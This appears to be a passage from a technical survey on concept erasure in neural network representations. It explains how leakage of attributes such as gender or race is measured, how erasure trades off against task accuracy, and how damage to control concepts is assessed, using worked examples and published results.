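Most of the leakage disappeared outside PAN16. The clearest exception was age in blogs, which the attacker predicted with 55.1% accuracy after adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that these would not bias the network's decisions on new data. They recommend testing for leakage on new samples and in other domains.

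Barrett and colleagues found that attackers trained on PAN16 did not transfer to new samples from blogs. This does not show that the encoder hides gender and age in those samples, because an old probe can fail on new vectors that still contain the concept. An attacker trained on the blogs might have found more. The PAN16 attackers also failed to transfer when the encoder had no adversarial training, so this test cannot distinguish successful removal from no removal.

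The tweets by 100 authors also show why the formula for the standard error needs independent examples. That collection has 49,600 tweets, which would put the standard error at 0.22 points. The 52.6% for gender would then be 11 standard errors above chance, yet Barrett and colleagues do not mark it as significant. Tweets by one author resemble each other, and a probe that gets one of them right will often get the others right too. If each author contributes m tweets, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two tweets by the same author, then n tweets are worth only about

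n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here m is 496. A correlation of just 0.05 would reduce 49,600 tweets to about 1,900 and raise the standard error to 1.1 points. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole authors, not single tweets, when they compute an interval.

### Testing for dependence without a probe

A permutation test asks whether the edited vectors and the concept labels are related more closely than they would be by chance. It needs some measure of dependence, and this need not involve a trained probe. A common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the kernel measure that Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder minimize. Akbari and colleagues give the usual estimate from n examples as

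HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K is an n × n table of similarities between vectors, usually from an RBF kernel. L is the same kind of table for the labels, with a 1 where two examples share a class and a 0 elsewhere. H is the matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. It subtracts row and column averages from the tables. The formula then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and takes the average. The result is large when examples with similar vectors tend to have the same label.

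Suppose there are four examples, where the first two share one vector and the last two share another. Similarity is 1 for identical vectors or labels and 0 for different ones. After centering, every entry in the vector and label similarity tables is +0.5 or −0.5. If the labels are man, man, woman, woman, the tables match in every entry and HSIC is 0.25. If the labels are man, woman, man, woman, half the entries match and half have opposite signs, so they cancel and HSIC is 0.

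With an RBF kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. With finite data, the estimate is above zero on average even then, partly because the formula also compares each example with itself. The raw value is therefore hard to interpret, which is why researchers use permutations:

1. Compute HSIC for the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and compute it again.
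3. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
4. Reject independence if the real value is among the highest 5%.

Simai and colleagues ran this test on held-out data with 500 permutations. They drew 20 separate subsamples of each size and counted how often the test rejected independence between the vectors and race.

| Dataset | Vectors | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
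| DIAL-Mention | Unedited | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Mention | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Unedited | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If race were absent, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. Ten or 13 rejections are very strong evidence that some information remains. Simai and colleagues emphasize that detecting this information takes thousands of examples, and that HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. Both points are fair, but the same vectors would have passed every test with only 1,000 examples, so a failure to reject independence depends as much on the sample size as on the edit.

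The HSIC test also detected leakage on DIAL-Sentiment, where a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbor classifier all scored within 1 point of the 63.1% majority baseline. When classes are this unequal, accuracy can miss leakage that HSIC detects.

HSIC can miss leakage, depending on the kernel. If the kernel is very narrow, each vector is similar only to itself, so K contains almost no information about which examples are alike. If it is very wide, all similarities are close to 1, and the small differences between them depend only on squared distances. After centering, HSIC then only compares the class means, so vectors edited by LEACE would pass even if a nonlinear probe could still predict the concept. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because the permuted values are computed with the same kernel.

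A common rule is to set the kernel's width to the median distance between examples. Simai and colleagues use this rule while training their eraser, and they also rescale every code to the same length. Running the test with several widths makes it less likely to miss a pattern, but researchers then have to adjust for the number of tests. One way is to take the largest standardized value over all widths and compare it with the same maximum in each shuffled dataset.

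## Concepts that are correlated with the task

A probe can predict a removed concept from information that the edit should keep. For example, if it predicts gender from profession, the leakage score stays above the baseline even when every other trace of gender is gone.

### The 80% and 70% limits

Suppose 1,000 biographies describe surgeons and nurses, and the two labels line up in 80% of cases:

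| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 400 | 100 |
| Nurses | 100 | 400 |

Both labels are balanced, so the majority baseline is 50% for each. If an edited vector encodes only the true profession, a profession probe scores 100%. A gender probe can predict "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse, which is correct for 800 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 80% and D_S is 30 points.

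The eraser can bring D_S to zero for every possible probe only by making the vectors independent of gender, and this limits how well anyone can predict profession from them. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives the limit from the base rates, meaning the share of each group in a task class. In this example, 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons.

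1. If the vectors are independent of gender, any classifier that uses them answers "surgeon" for the same share q of men and of women.
2. Since 80% of men are surgeons, the error rate among men is at least |0.8 − q|.
3. Since 20% of women are surgeons, the error rate among women is at least |q − 0.2|.
4. These two distances add up to at least 0.6, whatever q is.

In general,

error rate among men + error rate among women ≥ difference in base rates.

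Men and women are equally common in the example, so the overall error rate is at least 30% and profession accuracy is at most 70%. An edit can reach this limit by starting from the vector that carries only the profession and changing its value to "nurse" for 150 male surgeons and to "surgeon" for 150 female nurses. Each gender then has 250 people with each value, and the vector still gives the right profession for 700 of the 1,000 people.

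Zhao and Gordon also cover partial erasure. With equally common classes, their result for the example becomes

profession accuracy ≤ accuracy of the best gender probe + 20 points.

Suppose someone uses a profession classifier's answers as guesses about gender, reading "surgeon" as "man". A guess can be wrong only if the classifier is wrong or the person is one of the 20% whose gender and profession labels don't follow this pairing. A profession accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees a gender accuracy of at least 70%. If a paper reported 90% for profession and 55% for gender on such data, its gender probe would have missed some gender information.

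Real trade-offs can be worse than the theoretical limit. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, a gap of 19.7 points. Without an adversary, the share of people classified as high earners differed by 18.9 points between men and women, and the error rates for the two groups added up to 27.5 points. With a strong adversary, the difference fell to 2.8 points and the sum of the errors rose to 36.0. The theorem's minimum for that sum is 16.9 points (19.7 − 2.8), so most of the error had other causes.

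### Leakage within each task class

Conditional leakage is leakage measured separately within each class of the task label. In the example, a researcher would train one gender probe on surgeons and another on nurses, then compare each with the baseline for its own profession.

Conditional leakage is zero for the vector that carries only the profession, because all surgeons have the same vector and a probe must give them all the same answer. The mutual information I(Z;C) is 0.28 bits but I(Z;C|Y) is 0, where Z is the vector, C is the concept and Y is the task label.

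Among surgeons, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. Comparing this with the overall baseline of 50% would suggest 30 points of leakage that don't exist. Balanced accuracy solves this problem if researchers compute it within each profession and then average the results. If they pool the professions first, a probe that predicts "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse has a balanced accuracy of 80%, although it has learned nothing from the vectors.

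### Independence, or independence given the task

Zero overall leakage means the vectors are independent of gender, so any classifier that uses only these vectors selects men and women at the same rate. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. Zero conditional leakage means the vectors are independent of gender among people with the same task label, such as surgeon or nurse. A classifier that predicts the label from these vectors alone then has the same error rates for men and women within each occupation, which is called equalized odds.

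The two scores can rank edits in opposite orders, as the example shows. Chance is 50% in both gender columns.

| What the edited vector carries | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy, overall | Gender, balanced accuracy within each profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true profession | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| The profession, changed for 300 people | 70% | 50% | 68.8% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

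Changing the profession encoded in 300 people's vectors makes the vectors independent of gender overall, but it leaks gender within each profession, because every surgeon whose vector encodes "nurse" is a man and every nurse whose vector encodes "surgeon" is a woman.

If the task and concept labels are binary and correlated, a vector can score zero on both leakage measures only if it contains no task information. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. If conditional leakage is zero, a given value of the vector occurs with some probability r among surgeons and s among nurses, regardless of gender. It therefore occurs with probability 0.8r + 0.2s among men and 0.2r + 0.8s among women. Unconditional leakage is zero only if these probabilities are equal, which requires r = s, so the value gives no information about profession. With the 28 professions in Bias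 in Bios, some task information can remain when both measures are zero, but not all of it if profession and gender are correlated.

Which score to use depends on the purpose of the edit. An employer who wants to shortlist men and women at equal rates needs low overall leakage. A researcher who wants to know whether a network encodes gender beyond what profession implies needs to measure conditional leakage, because overall leakage includes the gender information that profession carries.

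### Low overall leakage with high conditional leakage

Conditional leakage can remain high after a linear eraser has done exactly what it promises. Suppose the original vector has two numbers, one for profession (+1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and one for gender (+1 for men, −1 for women). The average profession value is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. LEACE has to make the averages equal, and the smallest edit that does so sets the gender number to zero and replaces the profession number with

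profession − 0.6 × gender.

This gives four values:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nurses | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Men and women now both average zero, so no linear predictor of gender has a lower loss than a constant guess. But among surgeons, a threshold at 1 separates men from women perfectly, and a threshold at −1 does the same among nurses.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a similar pattern in real data. They used four datasets, each with a two-class task and a two-class concept. Two were DIAL-Mention and the surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, and the others were:

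- **Waterbirds:** photographs of land birds and waterbirds, with the background (land or water) as the concept.
- **Jigsaw:** online comments labeled as toxic or not, where the concept is whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

They reduced every vector to 128 numbers and compared erasers at settings where overall linear leakage was below 10%. Their leakage score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction. For conditional leakage, they trained a separate linear probe within each task class and chose the probe for each test example by its true task label.

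The table gives the conditional scores for some of these erasers. KRaM is a nonlinear eraser that pushes apart examples with similar concept labels. TCR-ERA, Pont and Garth's own eraser, trains a small network to make the concept harder for a linear probe to predict while keeping the task predictable. TCR-DIS is a preparatory step meant to separate the concept from the task before another eraser runs.

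| Eraser | Waterbirds | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 98.6% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
| INLP | 60.6% | 77.6% | 34.5% | 30.0% |
| LEACE | 72.4% | 95.1% | 38.1% | 33.4% |
| Obliviator | 63.3% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 24.3% |
| KRaM | 44.6% | 58.7% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| TCR-ERA | 51.9% | 91.8% | 34.1% | 24.8% |
| TCR-DIS, then LEACE | 60.8% | 95.8% | 30.4% | 10.2% |

On the biographies, LEACE barely reduced conditional leakage. TCR-ERA looked almost perfect by overall leakage, at only 1.88%, but its conditional leakage was higher than that of INLP, Obliviator or KRaM. KRaM had lower conditional leakage, but it also reduced the accuracy of a profession probe from 96.8% to 68.2%.

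The overall score for TCR-ERA is misleading even about what a linear rule can do. After the edit, a linear probe still predicted profession with 92.7% accuracy. Profession and gender match for 88.5% of the test biographies, so predicting gender from that probe's output must be right at least 81% of the time. The linear gender probe did not learn this rule, and its balanced accuracy was about 51%. The LEACE example suggests why. In that example, reading every positive value as "man" is right for 80% of people but does not lower the loss, so a probe trained to minimize loss does not learn to do it.

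In the other three datasets, task and concept agree in 90% to 95% of training examples but in only 50% of test examples. A probe that has learned to infer the concept from the task is therefore right about half the time on the test set, so the overall test score doesn't reflect this kind of leakage. In the biographies, task and concept agree equally often in the training and test data.

Conditional scores can also be noisy, because the rarest combinations may have very few examples. The Waterbirds training data contain only 56 waterbirds on land, and the probe for waterbirds has to learn to distinguish these from 1,057 waterbirds on water.

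### What skewed sampling does to an eraser

Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race and sentiment to see how it affects Obliviator. They took vectors for the DIAL-Sentiment tweets from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis, and erased race without giving Obliviator any sentiment labels. In the most skewed sample, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 20% in Standard American English, and the shares were reversed for the sad tweets. As the skew increased, sentiment accuracy fell for the same amount of race leakage.

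Akbari and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly vectors and race depend on each other in the full population, and that this bias makes it harder to find an edit that preserves the sentiment.

The base-rate limit is another possible explanation. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the most skewed sample has the same proportions as the surgeon and nurse example. Any eraser that makes the vectors independent of race in that sample then limits sentiment accuracy on it to at most 70%. Because the experiment changed only the skew, it cannot distinguish this limit from a weakness in Obliviator's estimates.

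If the correlation is an accident of sampling, researchers can weight the examples so that all four combinations of sentiment and dialect count equally. The two labels are then independent in the weighted data, so an eraser no longer has to remove sentiment to hide race. This requires sentiment labels, and it changes the question to how much leakage there would be in a population without the correlation.

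### When the eraser's own probe uses task features

Correlation can also mislead the probe that a concept-removal method uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a concept probe may rely on task features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof is for max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples.

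Here is a small case with one number for gender and one for profession:

| Group | Gender value | Profession value |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurses | 3 | −1 |
| Female surgeons | −3 | 1 |
| Female nurses | −1 | −1 |

A probe that uses only the gender value classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest examples to its boundary, at a distance of 1, are male surgeons and female nurses. Their professions also point to their gender. A probe that adds the gender and profession values still classifies everyone correctly, and the distance grows to 1.41. A max-margin probe therefore uses the sum.

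INLP would then remove the vectors' component along this slanted direction. Male surgeons and female nurses would end up at (0, 0), which makes their professions indistinguishable. Male nurses would end up at (2, −2) and female surgeons at (−2, 2), so their edited vectors would still contain gender information. If the groups have the same sizes as before, the best possible profession accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, whereas deleting the gender value would have left it at 100%. The average vectors of men and women still differ, so INLP would run again and delete everything that is left.

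Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by starting from "clean" task classifiers, each trained only on examples with the same concept value so that it could not learn to use the concept. A good eraser should not change the predictions of such a classifier. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced task accuracy to 50% at every level of correlation, and sooner when the correlation was stronger.

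They found similar damage in three real datasets:

- On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, task accuracy ended at chance whenever the two labels were correlated.
- On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, it fell below 60% in the correlated settings.

Stopping INLP early did not reliably help. In the synthetic data with 80% agreement, task accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. By then, INLP had made a clean classifier depend on sentence length, the concept being removed, and changing the length changed the predicted probability by about 25 points.

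These tests kept the classifiers frozen while the vectors changed. A frozen classifier can fail even when the information is still in the vectors, as can a concept probe trained before the edit. But Pont and Garth trained new task probes after each edit, and INLP still reduced profession accuracy from 96.8% to 71.7%.

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues compared the classifier with a clean one on the examples where task and concept disagree. Their spuriousness score is

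|1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|,

with both accuracies measured on those examples. A classifier that scores 60% where a clean one scores 80% has a spuriousness of 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and on the tweets it made no significant difference.

On MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy also stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the task and concept labels agreed. Kumar and colleagues point out that this would happen even after perfect removal, because the task features still predict the concept. But a probe can reach the same accuracy when the concept's own features remain. If the labels agree 80% of the time, a probe accuracy of 80% is therefore possible whether removal succeeded or failed. Conditional leakage can help distinguish the two cases.

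Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. LEACE uses a formula instead of a probe, but the correlation still affects it. If a vector contains only the profession, LEACE has to delete that information, because the vector's average differs between men and women. In the example with two numbers, LEACE gives female surgeons a value of 1.6 and male surgeons 0.4, so a profession classifier that ignored gender before the edit now gives them different scores. Both results occur because LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about gender, including what profession reveals.

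Later methods try to protect the task explicitly. SPLINCE is a variant of LEACE that also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. In Pont and Garth's comparison on the biographies, this extra constraint did not help, as a new profession probe scored 76.5% after SPLINCE and 76.6% after LEACE. TCR-ERA kept profession accuracy at 92.7%, which largely answers the complaint about damage to the task. It did less to fix incomplete removal, since a nonlinear gender probe trained on the same edited vectors reached a leakage score of 97.8%, compared with 98.9% before the edit.

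## Measuring damage to other attributes

If an eraser removes profession along with gender, its leakage score can still look perfect, so researchers measure the damage to control concepts separately.

### Accuracy on a control concept

Avitan and colleagues train one probe for a control concept on the original vectors and another on the edited vectors. If Y_clean and Y_edit are the two test accuracies, then

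ΔY = Y_edit − Y_clean

D_Y = max(0, −ΔY).

If a profession probe scores 80% before the edit and 77% after it, ΔY is −3 points and D_Y is 3 points. If it instead scores 82% after the edit, ΔY is +2 points and D_Y is 0. A surgicality budget limits D_Y.

An eraser that uses only the vector can't add information, so if profession becomes easier to predict after erasure, the gain must come from chance or from existing information becoming easier to learn. Setting gains to zero may therefore not be harmless, even though nobody minds if profession becomes easier to predict.

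Small changes can arise by chance. Suppose that exactly one of the two probes is right on 10% of 2,400 test texts. The standard error of ΔY is then about √(0.1/2,400), or 0.65 points. Even if an edit did no damage, D_Y would average about 0.26 points, because it counts random losses but sets random gains to zero.

Larger gains suggest that the clean probe learned poorly. After Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to gender in Gemma-3-12B, profession accuracy rose by 3.5 points. After they deleted two more of the thousands of directions, it fell to 8.7 points below the clean score. Two directions could cause a 12-point swing if profession depends heavily on them, but fresh gender probes were also erratic on this model's vectors. If the clean profession probe scored several points below its achievable accuracy, D_Y understates the damage by about that much.

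D_Y can also miss a loss that follows a gain. When the concept was safety, LEACE raised the accuracy of the control concept, helpfulness, by 3.8 points in the same model. The full pipeline, MANCE++, applies LEACE, deletes the two further directions and then runs MANCE, and it ended with a ΔY of 0.0. The steps after LEACE therefore lowered helpfulness accuracy by 3.8 points, but D_Y was zero both before and after them.

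After MANCE++, ΔY for helpfulness rounds to 0.0 in 10 of the 13 models, so the two probes' correct-answer counts differed by at most one text in 2,400. Two separately trained probes rarely agree so closely unless each predicts a single label for every text. LEACE raised helpfulness accuracy in nine models and lowered it in none. Both patterns would make sense if the clean probe was already at its majority baseline, since the control accuracy would then have had almost no room to fall. Comparing Y_clean with that baseline would show whether it was.

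For CelebA, ΔY is the change in mean accuracy over five control attributes. A loss of 5 points on one attribute and no change on the other four gives a D_Y of 1 point. Because the formula takes the mean before setting anything to zero, a gain on one attribute can also cancel a loss on another. Reporting the largest loss next to the mean would reveal both cases.

### Choosing the control concepts

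Avitan and colleagues use one control for each text concept and two sets of five controls for each CelebA attribute:

| Concept removed | Control | What the choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Profession | Whether an attribute correlated with the concept survives |
| Safety | Helpfulness | Whether a different judgment about the same pair of responses survives |
| Sycophancy | Answer preference | Whether the preferred answer can still be predicted without the signal for sycophancy |
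| A CelebA attribute | The five most correlated attributes | Whether the edit can separate the concept from things that usually accompany it |
| A CelebA attribute | The five least correlated attributes | Whether the edit damages things that have little to do with the concept in the data |

A loss on a strongly correlated control is hard to interpret because complete removal may make part of it unavoidable, as the surgeon and nurse example showed. Correlation doesn't explain a loss on an uncorrelated control, which may occur because the network stores the control and the removed concept along overlapping directions, or because the eraser changed more than it needed to.

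The controls most correlated with a concept may still be only weakly correlated with it. For "Male", the five most correlated controls have absolute correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with the concept, and the five least correlated have 0.02 to 0.10. For "Pale Skin", even the five most correlated controls reach only 0.09 to 0.12, which is about the same as the highest values among the five least correlated controls for "Male". An average over all 40 attributes therefore mixes concepts that have strongly correlated controls with concepts that don't.

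The five controls may also provide fewer than five separate tests. Two of the controls for "Male", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Heavy Makeup", have a correlation of 0.82.

A method that destroys the entire representation would generally fail the test with uncorrelated controls, although Avitan and colleagues write that it would pass. If every face had the same vector, a probe for any attribute could only guess the most common class, however weakly that attribute correlates with the concept. The method could pass only if the controls were so imbalanced that guessing already did well. For example, if 95% of faces lack a control attribute and a probe on the original vectors scores 96%, destroying the representation lowers accuracy by only one point. Balanced accuracy would show the damage more clearly.

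### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Accuracy reflects only which answer a probe gives. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compare the probabilities behind the answers. They study edits meant to reveal how a model uses a property, including edits that remove the property and edits that flip it.

The test case is subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the model has to fill the gap with "locks", because "boy" is singular. The edit targets the subject's grammatical number. The control is the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys", which should not affect the verb.

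Canby and colleagues train "validation probes" for both properties on unedited vectors. They use separate sentences from those used to build the edits, and choose them so that the two properties are independent. Otherwise, the probe for one noun could partly rely on the other. The probes reach 99.4% accuracy for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

The scores use total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

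- **Completeness** measures how close the probe's probabilities for the target are to the goal. For an edit that removes a property with k possible values, the goal is equal probabilities, and completeness is 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × TV(after, equal). For an edit that flips the property, the goal is certainty about the new value, and completeness is 1 − TV(after, goal).
- **Intervention selectivity** measures how little the probabilities for the control change. It is 1 − TV(after, before)/m, where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities.
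- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), where C is average completeness and S is average selectivity.

Suppose after an edit meant to remove the subject's number, the probe gives 70% for singular and 30% for plural. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. For the other noun, the probe's probability for singular falls from 90% before the edit to 72% after it, a distance of 0.18. The largest possible change is 0.9, which would put all the probability on plural. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.9 = 0.8, and reliability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8/1.4 = 0.69.

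The control probe still predicts "singular", so its accuracy on this sentence hasn't changed and ΔY would not show the effect. Selectivity also falls when the probe becomes more confident in the correct answer, a change that D_Y would count as no damage.

The harmonic mean penalizes edits that do well on only one score. An edit that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1, but its completeness is near zero if the probe was confident to begin with, so its reliability is near zero too.

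The table shows the main results for BERT's last layer. Canby and colleagues tuned the strength of each edit to maximize reliability. RLACE is a linear eraser that finds the directions to delete by training a classifier and a projection against each other. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to move vectors across the classifiers' decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change vectors by attacking a neural-network probe.

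| Edit | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Making an edit stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The three attacks were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

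The validation probes never train on edited vectors, so they can fail on them, like any probe trained before the edit. The low completeness of INLP and RLACE therefore does not mean that a fresh probe could recover the subject's number. Suppose an edit moves every vector to a single point. No information about number remains, but if the point lies on the plural side of the probe's boundary, the probe predicts "plural" with high confidence for every sentence, and completeness is close to 0.

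Canby and colleagues defend this choice for their purpose because the model's later layers are not retrained after the edit either. They suggest that removal scores poorly because the subject of an English sentence always has a grammatical number, so the probes were not trained on anything like the edited vectors. For protecting an attribute, they agree that the right test is a probe trained on the edited vectors, with the label distribution as the goal.

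### The same scores on other models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The paper's method, HDMI, flips a property without a probe by moving the vector so that the model gives a higher probability to one next word, such as "are", than to another, such as "is". On the same collection of agreement sentences, HDMI's reliability was 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia, higher than that of AlterRep, FGSM or PGD.

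The table compares intervention selectivity on these sentences. The BERT figures come from Canby and colleagues, whose control had two values. Khorasani and colleagues added a third value for sentences without a noun in that position.

| Edit | BERT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| HDMI | – | 0.81 | 0.85 |

AlterRep is more selective than FGSM on two models and far less selective on the third. A damage score for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. FGSM was almost perfectly selective on Pythia, but its completeness there was only 0.44.

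Khorasani and colleagues also use CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that each test a grammatical rule. Here the control is the type of the most recent preposition, in five categories: none; "of"; "in"; "with" or "by"; and any other. Many selectivity scores are exactly 1. In the task where "John walked because" should continue with "he", all four methods score 1 on both models.

These perfect scores may be due more to the control than to the edits. If every sentence in a task has the same kind of preposition, or none, the control probe learns only one answer and will probably keep giving it however the vector changes. The probe can detect damage to a control concept only if that concept varies in the test data.

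### Measures that need no labels

Some measures don't require a list of control concepts. One is how far the edit moves the vectors, usually calculated as the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors. LEACE minimizes this distance among edits that give its linear guarantee, and MANCE caps it in every round.

Reconstruction error is another measure of damage. Researchers train a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the edited one, then divide the average squared error by the variance of the original vectors. The decoder can also receive the concept label, as in the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues. The error then excludes what the label can restore, so it comes closer to measuring unintended loss.

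Both measures give most weight to the directions in which vectors vary most, which may not be the important ones. Suppose a vector has two independent components, each with a mean of zero. The first, a, has a variance of 99 and encodes nothing of interest. The second, b, is +1 or −1 with equal probability and encodes a control concept. The table compares three edits. The "frozen probe" in it was trained on the original vectors.

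| Edit | Average squared distance | Reconstruction error | Fresh control probe | Frozen control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set b to zero | 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Set a to zero | 99 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap a and b | 200 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Setting b to zero appears almost harmless when measured by distance and reconstruction error, but it destroys the control concept. Setting a to zero leaves the control concept intact, although it scores very badly on both measures. Swapping the two numbers moves the vectors the farthest but loses no information, because swapping them again restores the original.

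Comparisons meant to hold distance constant can also mislead. Avitan and colleagues tested whether restricting the direction of edits protects control concepts by comparing MANCE++ with a variant that can move vectors in any direction. They gave the variant the average step coefficient of MANCE++, 29.31. But in MANCE, a vector moves by this coefficient times the size of its component along the edit direction, so equal coefficients do not guarantee equal distances.

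Suppose two vectors have components of 0.02 and 1, and MANCE lets each move by one unit. Their coefficients are then 50 and 1, which average 25.5. Applying 25.5 to both vectors moves them by 0.51 and 25.5 units, an average of about 13 units instead of 1. If the variant otherwise keeps MANCE's formula, some of its extra damage to control concepts may come from the longer moves rather than their direction.

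A third measure is the increase in language-model loss. Researchers put the edited vectors back into the model, run the later layers, and measure the cross-entropy of its next-word predictions on ordinary text. An increase of 0.1 nats per word means the typical probability of the correct word fell by about 10%.

Language-model loss reflects damage to anything that helps the model predict text, labeled or not. But it also reflects the loss of the removed concept itself. If gender helps the model choose between "he" and "she", removing gender should raise the loss even if the edit changes nothing else.

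### Comparing an edit with random deletions

Part of the damage may come from deleting many directions, whichever directions they are. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced a control for this in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes a property from a model's vectors and measures how the model's performance changes. They compare that change with the change from deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletions do as much harm, the harm is not evidence that the property mattered. The same comparison works for damage to control concepts.

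Suppose the original vectors have 768 numbers with equal, independent noise. A balanced two-class control concept shifts the vectors along one direction, and the best probe for it is 84.1% accurate. Deleting r random directions multiplies the distance between the class averages by about √(1 − r/768), because part of the shift lies in the deleted directions, but leaves the noise in the remaining directions unchanged. Deleting 8 directions lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, and deleting 300 lowers it by about 5.9 points. If an eraser removed 300 directions and lowered the control concept's accuracy by 7 points, most of that loss would be expected from deleting 300 random directions.

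Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Random directions mostly overlap little with the few highest-variance directions, while an eraser may remove them. The eraser can then do more damage than the random control even if it removes nothing specifically related to the concept. To account for this, researchers can also choose random deletions that remove as much variance as the eraser does, and average the result over many draws.

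Linear erasers differ widely in how many directions they delete. For a property with k classes, making the class averages equal requires deleting at most k − 1 directions. INLP deletes one direction per round for a two-class property and, as Canby and colleagues note, one per class per round when there are more classes. With 17 classes, 20 rounds of INLP delete up to 340 directions, although 16 would be enough to make the averages equal.

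In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) describe INLP as making random changes to the vectors in addition to removing the target information. They report that LEACE and mean projection, which deletes the directions that separate the class averages, remove that information in a more targeted way. Pont and Garth's results on the biographies are consistent with this, since LEACE lowered profession accuracy somewhat less than INLP did. But both losses were large, so even an eraser that deletes few directions can do a lot of damage when the control correlates with the concept.

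### What control probes miss

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their surgicality scores cover only the control concepts they listed. A short list can miss damage. If an edit harms 10% of the attributes that someone cares about, the probability that five randomly chosen controls are all unharmed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 29 controls. Controls chosen for their correlation with the concept are more likely to detect damage to correlated attributes, but they provide little evidence about other attributes.

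A fresh control probe can also adapt to changes that the model cannot. When a and b swap positions, a fresh probe learns to read b from its new position, so ΔY is zero. The model's next layer still reads b's old position, which now contains a. A frozen control probe would reveal the problem, and so would language-model loss if predicting the text requires b.

A frozen probe can overstate damage. Many networks subtract each vector's own average before a layer uses it, so adding the same constant to all its numbers changes nothing for that layer, but it can move the vector across a frozen probe's boundary. If the frozen probe fails and a fresh probe succeeds, the information is still there but has changed form, and only running the model can show whether its later layers can use it.

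Control scores also depend on the type of probe. When Canby and colleagues replaced their neural-network validation probes with linear ones, the selectivity of INLP, RLACE and AlterRep fell. These edits are linear, and a neural network can use nonlinear traces of the control attribute that a linear probe cannot. A linear probe can therefore show damage even when a stronger probe could still recover the information. A probe too weak to learn the control attribute even from the original vectors would show no damage.

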